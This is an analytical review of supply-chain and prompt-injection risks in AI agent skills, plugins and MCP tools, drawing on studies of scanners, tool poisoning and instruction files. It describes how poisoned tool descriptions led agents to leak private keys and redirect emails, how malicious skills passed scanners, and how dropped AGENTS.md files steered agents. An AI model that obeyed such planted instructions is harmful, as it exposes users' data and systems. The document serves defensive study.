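AIR built a skill that designs web pages and had it refer the agent for setup instructions to an outside site, which AIR controlled and could change at any time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and changed the page. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The test was designed to be harmless and collected only email addresses, though AIR has since described it as seizing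 control of the agents.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the public traces on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill to a collection, the review and the file itself, which was still available there on 23 September. Hoppe points out that the instructions followed ordinary good practice for a new software product, except that the link led to the wrong site. A reviewer could have caught this only by checking who owned the address. The number of agents is still AIR's own figure.

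Jiang and colleagues describe this problem of the altered web page. A reviewer could reject skills that fetch instructions from addresses their publisher does not own, but many legitimate skills link to another company's documentation. Without that rule, the harness has to treat the fetched page as untrusted text, whatever the skill's tier.

### Repositories taken over from their maintainers

Many marketplaces link to skills in repositories that other people control, rather than storing the skills themselves. If a repository gets a new owner, the listing can keep its name and reputation even though a stranger now supplies the files.

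AIR's *Plugin4Shell* counts 925 skills already in use that outsiders had hijacked by taking over their repositories, and estimates that 134,000 agents were affected. *Context Matters*, an academic study by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), found the same weakness in seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have taken over. Marketplaces still pointed to them for 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. The researchers demonstrated the risk but did not report that anyone had exploited it.

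Listings also go out of date without anyone acting maliciously. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed but that were no longer in the linked repositories. A marketplace that doesn't detect missing skills may also fail to detect a change in a skill's owner.

In these cases, the person who earned the publisher's good record no longer controls the skill. A harness could lower the skill's tier whenever its repository is transferred, renamed or recreated, until someone reviews it again. Pinning the skill to the hash of a reviewed version should also protect users, if the harness checks the hash.

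### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in four widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the plugin version that a marketplace had pinned but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. The new code ran with the user's rights, and the user did not have to approve anything or open the plugin.

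To exploit the flaw, an attacker still needed control of the repository. A hostile author already has that control, and someone who takes over an abandoned project gains it. Pinning is meant to guard against both. The flaw therefore hurt careful organisations most, because they had paid for a review and relied on the pin to keep that review valid.

AIR says that only a change in the agent can fully restore the guarantee, and tells users to update their agents. Its description implies a simple fix, in which the agent checks a downloaded plugin against the pinned hash and refuses to install it if they differ. Marketplaces can partly protect users by accepting plugins only from code hosts that block one form of the attack, but this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI.

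AIR notes that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, and it calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem. The claim to be first is overstated, given AIR's earlier work on hijacked repositories. The narrower finding that four makers separately left out the same check matters more for trust tiers, because it means a harness may show a plugin as pinned without having verified anything.

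### How scanners miss malicious skills

*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills.sh directory alone listed over 1.3 million skills on 18 October 2026. With that many skills, most reviews will be automated.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes a test of the scanners used by ClawHub and skills.sh, along with Cisco's open-source scanner. The company, which sells security consulting, wrote four openly malicious skills and got malicious skills past all of these scanners. Three of the four took less than an hour in total to devise and build. Some succeeded because a scanner stopped reading too early or ignored certain types of file. Another got past the model reviewing it by including a plausible business explanation for a dangerous setting. That one took a few hours of trial and error, which was possible because the company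 could test its attempts against the scanner.

Trail of Bits sent Cisco improvements that close some of these gaps, but it doesn't expect any scanner to detect malicious skills reliably. It advises organisations to maintain their own collections of approved skills, and offers one itself.

Real attackers have also got past scanners. Of the 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 82 posed as harmless tools, and most of these escaped both Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. In the ClawHub data, 192 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict had no SkillSpector findings. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the location of the evidence, which was often in bundled code or in the history of the package and its publisher.

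### False alarms on official skills

Scanners also flag many harmless extensions. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector on 53 skills that Workloft Labs had installed, using only the scanner's fixed patterns and no model. Six were the company's own skills, and all six passed. The other 47 came with tools the company used every day. SkillSpector recommended against installing 15 skills, almost all of them official vendor plugins.

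Churchill read the findings and saw that the scanner had flagged a warning that told the agent to ignore suspicious instructions in folder names. The scanner had matched the example inside the warning. Another finding was about a test script that read its own settings and started a program, as test scripts normally do.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem in a library of research skills. A scanner reported critical findings in 11 of the library's skills. Eight only declared that they needed a key for a particular service, which the library's maintainers had already identified as a common false alarm. The maintainers wrote the paper and have an interest in clearing their own work, but they also acknowledged and fixed one genuine problem. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills by their main instruction files and found that the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate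 security tools.

Trail of Bits noticed that an official Anthropic skill for office documents also contains a script that looks highly suspicious because it loads compiled code in an unusual way. The script is probably a workaround for a restriction in Anthropic's sandbox. Cisco's scanner gave it only low and medium ratings, apparently because the scanner's model treated the explanation in the file as true. The malicious test skill had passed the scan for the same reason.

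Scanners often disagree. Three scanners on ClawHub disagreed about whether to flag a skill in 23,702 of the 61,990 cases they all covered, and all three flagged it in only 446. Xiong and Zhang asked two experienced annotators to judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner found 61% of the skills that the annotators thought deserved a closer look, and the other two found 22% and 25%. Depending on the scanner, the annotators agreed with 51% to 75% of its flags. They would want a closer look at an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

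Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Gao and colleagues compared reports from four scanners on 386 skills and sorted the findings by how the suspected attack would work. In 79.9% of cases, only one scanner reported the problem. Combining scanners can therefore reveal more problems, but the combined report will also include each scanner's false alarms.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

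*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's scanner, with its default settings, caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. With a small language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more benign ones. The researchers' own system, which also runs each skill in a restricted sandbox, caught 68 malicious skills and flagged five benign ones.

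These results look different in a marketplace where malicious skills are rare. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and f the share of benign skills that it flags. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The last two columns of the table apply this reasoning to the test results, using the 0.16% rate from Liu and colleagues. With no scan, 16 skills in every 10,000 would be malicious.

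| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Malicious skills per 1,000 flagged | Malicious skills per 10,000 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default settings | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 | 2 | 7 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 16 | 3 |

Even with the best system, almost every flag would be a false alarm, mainly because malicious skills are so rare. A somewhat better scanner wouldn't change that. A pass would reduce the risk to about a fifth of what it was. But the calculation assumes that attackers don't test their skills against the scanner first, and Trail of Bits found that doing so takes little time. The test also included only 60 benign skills, so the best system's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

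Other tests show the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 50.4% and 17.4% for two existing scanners on a benchmark of 1,650 skills. Their own scanner had a rate of 1.13% but missed nearly a quarter of the malicious skills. They also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about their scanner. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that a scanner with few false alarms can miss most of the malicious skills.

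Marketplaces can flag more skills than people can review by hand. Holzbauer and colleagues found that in March, ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23.0% and SkillsDirectory 6.0%. If the skills.sh rate had stayed the same, skills.sh would have had about 300,000 flagged skills by October. With that many, a marketplace has to either block large numbers of honest authors or let flagged skills through.

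### What origin adds to a scan

Information about a skill's origin can help sort these alarms. For example, a skill that manages cloud servers is much less alarming inside an established project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill and its repository, considering whether the skill fitted the surrounding project and the project's age, activity, size and popularity. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

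This probably clears some malicious skills too, because an attacker who takes over an old, active repository inherits the features that the method counts as signs of safety. The method is best suited to deciding which alarms a person should read first, which is how the researchers describe their score.

A package's provenance can also reveal problems that scanners miss. In the ClawHub data, 24.3% of malicious verdicts had no supporting signal from any scanner. The registry based these verdicts on provenance, metadata and moderation history. Because the verdicts are the registry's own judgements, they show that its moderators find provenance useful, but not how often the verdicts are correct.

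None of the incidents above began with an established company deliberately publishing a malicious extension under its own name, so deliberate malice is probably less likely when the publisher is both verified and established. Verification of a new account doesn't support the same conclusion. Established companies can also release flawed software, as the makers of the four agents did in the case of Plugin4Shell.

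A review indicates only that the reviewer recognised nothing malicious in one version of the files. It is weak evidence of safety if an attacker has already practised getting past the same scanner.

For the developer with the release-notes agent, this is a good reason to choose a calendar server from the calendar company over an identical-looking one from a stranger. It is a much weaker reason to let that server run without limits, because that requires confidence that the remaining risk is very small, not just lower than the other server's.

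### The missing figures on harm by tier

The studies above count malicious skills in whole registries. To test whether trust tiers predict safety, researchers would need to measure how often extensions in each tier cause harm, using the same definition of harm and the same checks for every tier. If one company reviewed an official catalogue and a different scanner examined a community registry, comparing the results would mostly measure how the two reviews differed.

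Counting malicious extensions may never show whether small, official catalogues are safer. When an audit of n extensions finds none that are malicious, the upper 95% confidence limit on the malicious rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 official extensions, that limit is 0.3%, nearly twice the rate that Liu and colleagues found in registries with no vetting. An audit would need to cover about 1,900 official extensions, all of them clean, before its result could suggest that the official catalogue was safer.

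Harm per installation would be a better measure, for example the number of confirmed thefts or destructive actions per 100,000 installations in a month. It would give a widely used extension more weight than one that nobody installs, and include harm from extensions that became malicious after approval. Researchers would also have to group the results by publisher, because a few accounts can dominate any rate calculated per skill. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which covers 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers, the median publisher had one listing and the largest had 266.

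Registries and harness makers hold most of the necessary data, including installations, updates, removals and the reasons for them. Outsiders can lose access to what little is public. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, its public archive of skill files became inaccessible and its website stopped showing the text of comments.

Even good figures on harm would need regular updating, because attackers respond to the tiers. The official tier may look safe partly because attackers find it easier to publish on an open registry. If harnesses begin to give official extensions much wider privileges, a stolen vendor account or hijacked official repository will become more valuable to attackers, and the past rate of harm will no longer reliably predict the future rate.

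## Can text from a low-trust extension direct high-trust tools?

An attacker may be able to use the official tier's privileges from a lower tier. In the release-notes example, a harness could put the outside company's calendar server in its lowest tier and let it only read dates and add events. But the server's text would still reach the model that operates the shell and the file editor. If that text leads the model to open the password file, the server has in effect used a high-tier tool from the lowest tier. Tiers that depend on the model's judgement therefore work only if the model reliably ignores such text.

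### Tool descriptions that users could not see

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company, which sells security tools for agents, pointed out that harnesses gave the model a tool's full description but typically showed the user a simplified version. A tool's author could therefore write instructions that only the model would read.

Invariant Labs tested this on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. After reading the tool's description, the agent opened the user's private keys and sent them to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the prompt did not show everything the agent was about to send, so even a careful user could have approved it without seeing any sign of the keys.

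In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server's description made the agent use the trusted server to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without the agent calling the malicious server's own tool, so blocking calls to that tool would not have helped. The session log would show only calls to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address in the arguments.

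A server could also change a tool's description after the user had approved it. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, noted that some harnesses showed users the original description but did not tell them about changes. He described another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which a server offered a harmless tool, then replaced its description with one that made the agent leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate WhatsApp server.

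Invariant Labs recommended showing users the text the model reads, and pinning each server and its tools. Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already hostile when the user approved it. Willison also pointed out that the WhatsApp server might be vulnerable even without a malicious server installed, because a stranger could send the user a message containing similar instructions.

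### How often models followed poisoned descriptions in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used models to help write 1,348 test cases. Each case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, whose description the researchers added to the server's real list. They counted an attack as successful if the model called one of the real tools to carry out the harmful action.

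The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable. For example, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 14.0% to 41.8% when reasoning was turned on. Wang and colleagues think the attacks exploited these models' greater skill at following instructions.

The models almost never recognised an attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Some failed attacks came close to succeeding. In 18.9% of failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, which did not count as a success.

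The most effective attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. They changed one of the tool's arguments, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the model chose. A permission rule that approves the email tool by name would allow such a call, and a user who had asked for an email would too if the permission prompt showed only the tool's name.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because every model tested dates from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues also recorded only the calls that the models requested and did not check what would have happened if a harness had run them.

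### Newer models and the same kind of attack

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios, most of which used tool descriptions, and executed the models' tool calls. They ran the test in July 2026, repeating it in eleven frameworks for building agents and once with no framework. Each agent had access to a planted secret, and a separate server recorded anything the agent sent to the attacker's address.

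Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs. In many of these successes, the agent made a call for the attacker but no request reached the recording server. The server received the secret in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks.

The rate at which models followed the attacker's instructions varied widely, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were also below 2%, while the older Sonnet 4.5 was at 14.5% and GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. In Wang and colleagues' test, greater capability had often made models more vulnerable, but the newest Claude models seem to have broken that pattern. Newer models are not always safer, though. Mistral Large 3 followed the attacker's instructions about twice as often as Mistral Large 2, at 43.7% against 21.6%.

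In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction. A harness therefore shouldn't treat a warning in the model's answer as evidence that the model did nothing harmful.

Shaikh and Montaruli caution that they built the scenarios from published techniques and gave every model the same ones. A model may have done well partly because it had seen similar attacks in training. The best models' low rates are good evidence that they resist familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that they resist new ones.

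*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found less consistent progress against attacks that use tools web pages offer to agents. It compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average success rate of one attack that relied on the wording of a tool's description fell from 35% to 17%, but the rate for another stayed at 36%. Two other attacks relied on the presence of a malicious tool rather than its wording, so better understanding of language may not help against them. They still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time with the newer models.

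### Who checks the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. Attacks succeeded 23.4% to 26.1% of the time in nine of their twelve setups, including the one with no framework. Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. AG2 (4.6%) runs tools in a way that rarely completed the outgoing request. Both effects came from ordinary software behaviour and didn't depend on how well the model judged the text.

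The results describe agents that developers build from these toolkits without adding permission rules or reviewing models. The researchers did not test Claude Code or Codex, where such checks might have stopped some of the calls.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which declined to treat any of the reported issues as security flaws. LangChain replied that its software was supposed to pass on what the server provided. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said they treat connected servers as trusted. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's development kit said the host should protect against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls, because an attacker would control any notification of a change.

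The host can detect changes to a server's tool descriptions by comparing hashes, as Bhatt and colleagues proposed and Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend. This works even if the server doesn't announce its changes, and the maintainers are right that a hostile server won't. Reviewing calls is also useful, but the reviewer may not know that a tool's description has changed since the user approved it.

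Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording is less reliable. The researchers' simple scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as recommending it for a particular type of file. Forbidding all mentions of other tools would therefore block some legitimate descriptions. A harness could more reasonably forbid only instructions about another server's tools, since an honest author would rarely need to include them.

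### Harmful commands in skill files

A skill's text influences the model more strongly than a tool description does, because the agent loads a skill in order to follow it. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when a skill's text includes a harmful command.

The researchers took 471 Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. In each run, the researchers put one file in a code repository and asked an agent to build a simple web app there. The agents were Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both could act without asking for approval.

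The table gives the outcomes of the 5,629 completed runs.

| Outcome | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to run the command | 2,705 (96.1%) | 2,081 (74.0%) |
| Recognised the command as unsafe and refused | 17 | 95 |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 |
| Mentioned the step but did not commit to it | 50 | 186 |
| Never mentioned the step | 44 | 377 |
| Total | 2,816 | 2,813 |

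The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 112 runs, or 1.99%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent had overlooked the step or moved on to the web app. The model that wrote the description made little difference. The type of command mattered more for Qwen Code, which agreed to 38.5% of the commands for sending data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

These percentages measure what the agents said they would do. The researchers confirmed that a command had run in only one case, which they attribute to a 120-second limit per run and to restrictions in the test environment. The high rates are therefore evidence that the text misled the agents, but not that it would have caused harm in 96% of real sessions.

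The labels are also uncertain for Qwen Code. Three models labelled each transcript, and Qwen Code's estimated rate ranged from 22.4% to 94.8% depending on which model's labels were used. A majority vote gave 71.6%, and a rule for clear statements of intent raised this to 74.0%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the models' votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%.

The request included instructions to look through the repository for available skills and carry out necessary steps without interaction, which may have made the agents more compliant. An agent could reasonably have taken these instructions as permission to follow the skill file, even though the user had not written the file or chosen to install it. The study also used only one template, which presented the command as routine setup, so a different template could have produced different rates.

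In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the state of the computer after each run, which makes their results a useful check. Their benchmark contains 879 attacks based on 71 skills, and in 687 of them the harmful content is in the skill from the start. Of those 687 attacks, 63.8% caused the intended harm on Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, the combination Yang and colleagues also used. The two studies used different attacks, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the lower one is probably closer to what a user should worry about.

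The attack's success rate was 86.3% against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 81.4% with GPT-5.5. It was lower against Claude Code, at 52.4% with Sonnet 4.6 and 27.4% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 explicitly refused in 37.8% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7's rate was low partly because the agent did not use the altered file in some runs. When it did, the attack succeeded 41.3% of the time.

In the other 192 attacks, a skill behaved harmlessly in its first session but changed its own files, then caused harm in a later session. Sonnet 4.6 refused only 2.1% of these attacks, compared with 25.3% when the harmful content was there from the start. The success rate barely changed, at 51.6%. A harness could catch such changes by checking the skill's hash each time it loads, without relying on the model to detect them.

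Ning and colleagues also found that agents usually ran a skill's helper scripts without reading them. In those cases the model decided whether to run a file that seemed to be a normal part of the skill without seeing the harmful content inside it.

### Instructions in tool results and web pages

The results are very different when the attacker's text is in something the agent reads during a task. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this with versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

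| Harness and model | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, in which a model reviews actions | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models with 720 attempts each, it represents about two successful attacks. The models therefore resisted nearly all the attacks, leaving almost none for auto mode to stop. The second model made a much bigger difference in Codex, where Auto-review reduced the success rate by more than two-thirds. Checks outside the main model seem to matter most when the main model is easier to mislead.

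Some details of the test limit the comparison between the companies. Both harnesses used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test excluded the protections in each company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol had more trouble with browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The finding of zero successes is also less certain than it would be with 720 different scenarios, because the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. No successes in 72 scenarios would be compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being able to succeed.

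Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. The attacks almost never worked on Anthropic's newer models, but nearly a fifth succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode, so attacks designed for one model can carry over to another company's. A determined attacker would tune an attack against the model that people actually use. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that it works 80% of the time. One working attack doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' figures, but it shows that a model can resist every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to others.

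### Why the same model resists one text and follows another

The studies used different models, but they also tested text that an agent has different reasons to follow.

| Study | Attacker's text | Should an agent normally follow such text? | Range of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tool descriptions | Only when using that tool | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Mostly tool descriptions | Only when using that tool | 0.4% to 49.7% |
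| Yang and colleagues | A skill file in the project | Yes, if the skill suits the task | 74.0% to 96.1% |
| Ning and colleagues | Installed skills, harmful from the start | Yes, if the skill suits the task | 27.4% to 86.3% |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Tool results and web pages | No | 0% to 19.03% |

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model. Saban tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with handwritten attacks in web pages and in skill files. None of the 140 web attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded. The most effective skill-file attack succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4.

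Three kinds of skill attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40 of 120 attempts, an average of 33.3%. All 40 successes came from one kind. The low average is not very reassuring, because an attacker who can test a skill before publishing it will choose the kind that works.

Saban attributes the difference to training. Public benchmarks have mostly covered attacks through the browser, so developers have had more examples to train against. If this is the main reason, the gap should shrink as developers focus more on skills.

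Another explanation is that attacks in skills are harder to separate from legitimate content. A model can summarise a web page correctly while ignoring every command on it, but a skill is useless if the model ignores all its commands. The model therefore has to judge each instruction by its content, often without knowing whether the user would object. If the user chose to install the skill, that choice also looks like consent to whatever it says.

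Ning and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of tasks with the original skills but 47.6% with the poisoned ones, while the completion rates of most other agents fell much less. The researchers think that Opus 4.7 sometimes rejected the useful parts of a skill along with the suspicious ones. More training might improve its judgement, but it is unlikely to produce a rule as simple as the one for web pages.

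Wang and colleagues also found that attacks do not transfer easily from one kind of text to another. When they put attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell to 0.1% or less, although the same model followed many instructions written specifically for descriptions. Good results on one kind of text therefore don't reliably predict results on the others, so a harness maker should test each kind separately.

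### Keeping the label with the text

All these tests assume that the model knows where a piece of text came from. But *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when a harness rebuilds the context for a new model call, text from a low-trust source can gain the same standing as a user's request.

A better model would not fix this, because a model that follows its user perfectly would also follow text that the harness had wrongly labelled as the user's. A permission classifier has the same problem. Claude Code's classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of consent, so a false label could make a stranger's request look like the user's permission.

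The harness therefore has to track where each text came from for as long as it uses the text. It should label the text with its source on arrival and store the label where the model cannot change it. Every copy, summary or saved note should then carry the label of its least trusted source, as in FIDES. If the harness cannot determine where a passage came from, it is safest to treat the passage as untrusted.

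The same applies to trust tiers. A harness may correctly place the calendar server in its lowest tier, but a later check can't use that tier if the harness no longer records which text came from the server.

### How much better models have changed

In little more than a year, the best models have reduced the success rate of known attacks through tool results and tool descriptions from tens of per cent to about 1% or less. For skills, the lowest success rate in these studies for attacks that were harmful from the start is 27.4%, with Opus 4.7. The skill studies did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

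Even a very low attack success rate can be too high for an extension with many users. AIR says its test skill reached about 26,000 agents. An attack that worked on 0.4% of that many agents would still have about 100 victims. The attacker could also exceed the average success rate by choosing the most effective attack.

Telling the model which extensions to distrust does not seem to be enough either. Ning and colleagues added a warning about malicious skills to the system prompt and repeated some of their more successful attacks. The warning helped some agents, but these attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against nearly all the agents. A harness that only writes "low trust" beside an extension's name relies on much the same kind of warning.

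A harness should not rely on the model alone to stop a low-trust extension from directing high-trust tools. Telling the model the extension's trust tier is still useful, but a sandbox, permission rule or session limit has to block the harmful action when the model fails to.

A direct test of whether future models could take over this job would use the same harness and harmful goals throughout. Researchers would place the attacker's instructions in a tool result, a tool description or an installed skill, and compare a trust tier that exists only as a label in the prompt with one that the harness enforces. Attackers would need to be free to tune their text against the exact model and classifier in use. The test should also include harmless skills with unusual instructions, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to follow any skill.

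Such a test would need about 3,000 independent scenarios, all without a successful attack, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeed. That is roughly forty times as many scenarios as Trajectory Labs used.

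## Should skills from the user, the project or the agent be trusted like the user?

In the release-notes example, the developer wrote the skill, but the harness has only a file in a folder. The same file could have come from a website, a colleague or the agent itself, and the model would read it the same way.

Instruction files raise the same problem. Codex, Cursor and several other agents load a file called AGENTS.md and treat its contents as standing instructions. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September if it finds no CLAUDE.md. These files apply from the start of every session in their folder, whereas a skill's instructions load only when a task calls for them.

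### Four origins of a local skill

A harness can verify that the user typed a message into the current session because it received the message directly. It has much less evidence of where a file came from.

| Origin of the text | What the harness can find out | What it usually cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | The file is in the user's own folder | Whether the user wrote it or pasted it |
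| The user copied it from elsewhere | The file is in the user's own folder | Who wrote it, and whether the user read it |
| It came with a shared repository | The project's version control includes the file | Whether the user has read it or agrees with it |
| The agent wrote it | The agent's file editor made the change, if the harness keeps a log | Whose text led the agent to write it |

The first two are the hardest to tell apart. Whether the developer writes a skill in a text editor or pastes one from a forum, a program running under the developer's account saves the file, so the operating system can't distinguish the two cases. Claude Code keeps user settings separate from shared project settings, but a file's location doesn't show who wrote it.

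Agent-written files should be the easiest to identify because the harness carries out the agent's edits. But a shell command can also change a file indirectly, so a complete record would require comparing the skill and instruction files before and after each command.

### The case for full trust

The user owns the machine and chose the instructions. Standing instructions save people from repeating themselves, and a harness that questioned each one would defeat that purpose. A carefully written skill may also be better evidence of what its author wants than a hurried request. Jiang and colleagues note that it is easier to validate human-written skills and to hold someone accountable for them.

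Distrusting the user's own skills would also add little protection against malware that can change files throughout the user's home folder. Such malware can usually do worse than edit a skill, without using the agent at all. For example, it could change the commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal.

This argument is sound for malware that is already running, but weaker for someone who can only save a text file on the computer and cannot run a program there.

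### An instruction file of unknown origin

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, describes such a case in *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026). The company stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

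Websites can save files to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems don't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't apply this check to text files. The agent then reads the text as instructions and follows them with its own permissions.

Forever Security reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. In the company's tests, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time with Codex and about half the time with Claude Code, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. The two tests differed, so these figures do not show which product is safer.

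The number of people exposed is also unclear. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. In its summary for managers, it reports that half of the companies it measured had employees using such agents at all. If both figures describe the same companies, nearly every company that uses agents has somebody running one in Downloads, which seems high.

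The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. That may be true of reading the file, but a harness could still treat the Downloads folder differently from a project folder, since the user has not chosen everything in Downloads.

### What a folder-trust prompt covers

Some harnesses ask users whether they trust a folder before loading its configuration. This prompt is useful when the files come from somebody else's project because, besides instructing the model, those files can set environment variables, grant permissions, and start hooks or MCP servers.

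Someone who accepts a project because they want to read its code may not realise that they have also accepted its instructions to the agent. If the harness remembers this acceptance, it will also apply to files added later, such as an AGENTS.md that a colleague adds the following week. If the accepted folder is Downloads, new files can arrive every day.

Files other than agent configuration can also be dangerous. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a received repository run commands through seven coding agents. The commands came from the repository's version-control settings, which a person checking for hostile instructions could easily overlook. Four of the flaws had no fix when the article appeared in September.

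### Gemini CLI in unattended runs

A trust prompt also needs someone to answer it, and many projects run agents unattended, for example to review code that outsiders submit. In these runs, Gemini CLI used to trust the project folder automatically and load its configuration. The agent could therefore accept settings from the people whose code it was reviewing, and a malicious environment variable in those settings could make it run an attacker's code.

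GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. It also reports that, in the mode that approves actions automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed part of the user's list of permitted tools, so a rule that allowed one harmless shell command in effect allowed any command.

Google published the advisory and fixes in April 2026, crediting researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security. Novee presented its findings at the Black Hat security conference in August. GitHub lists the flaw as GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g.

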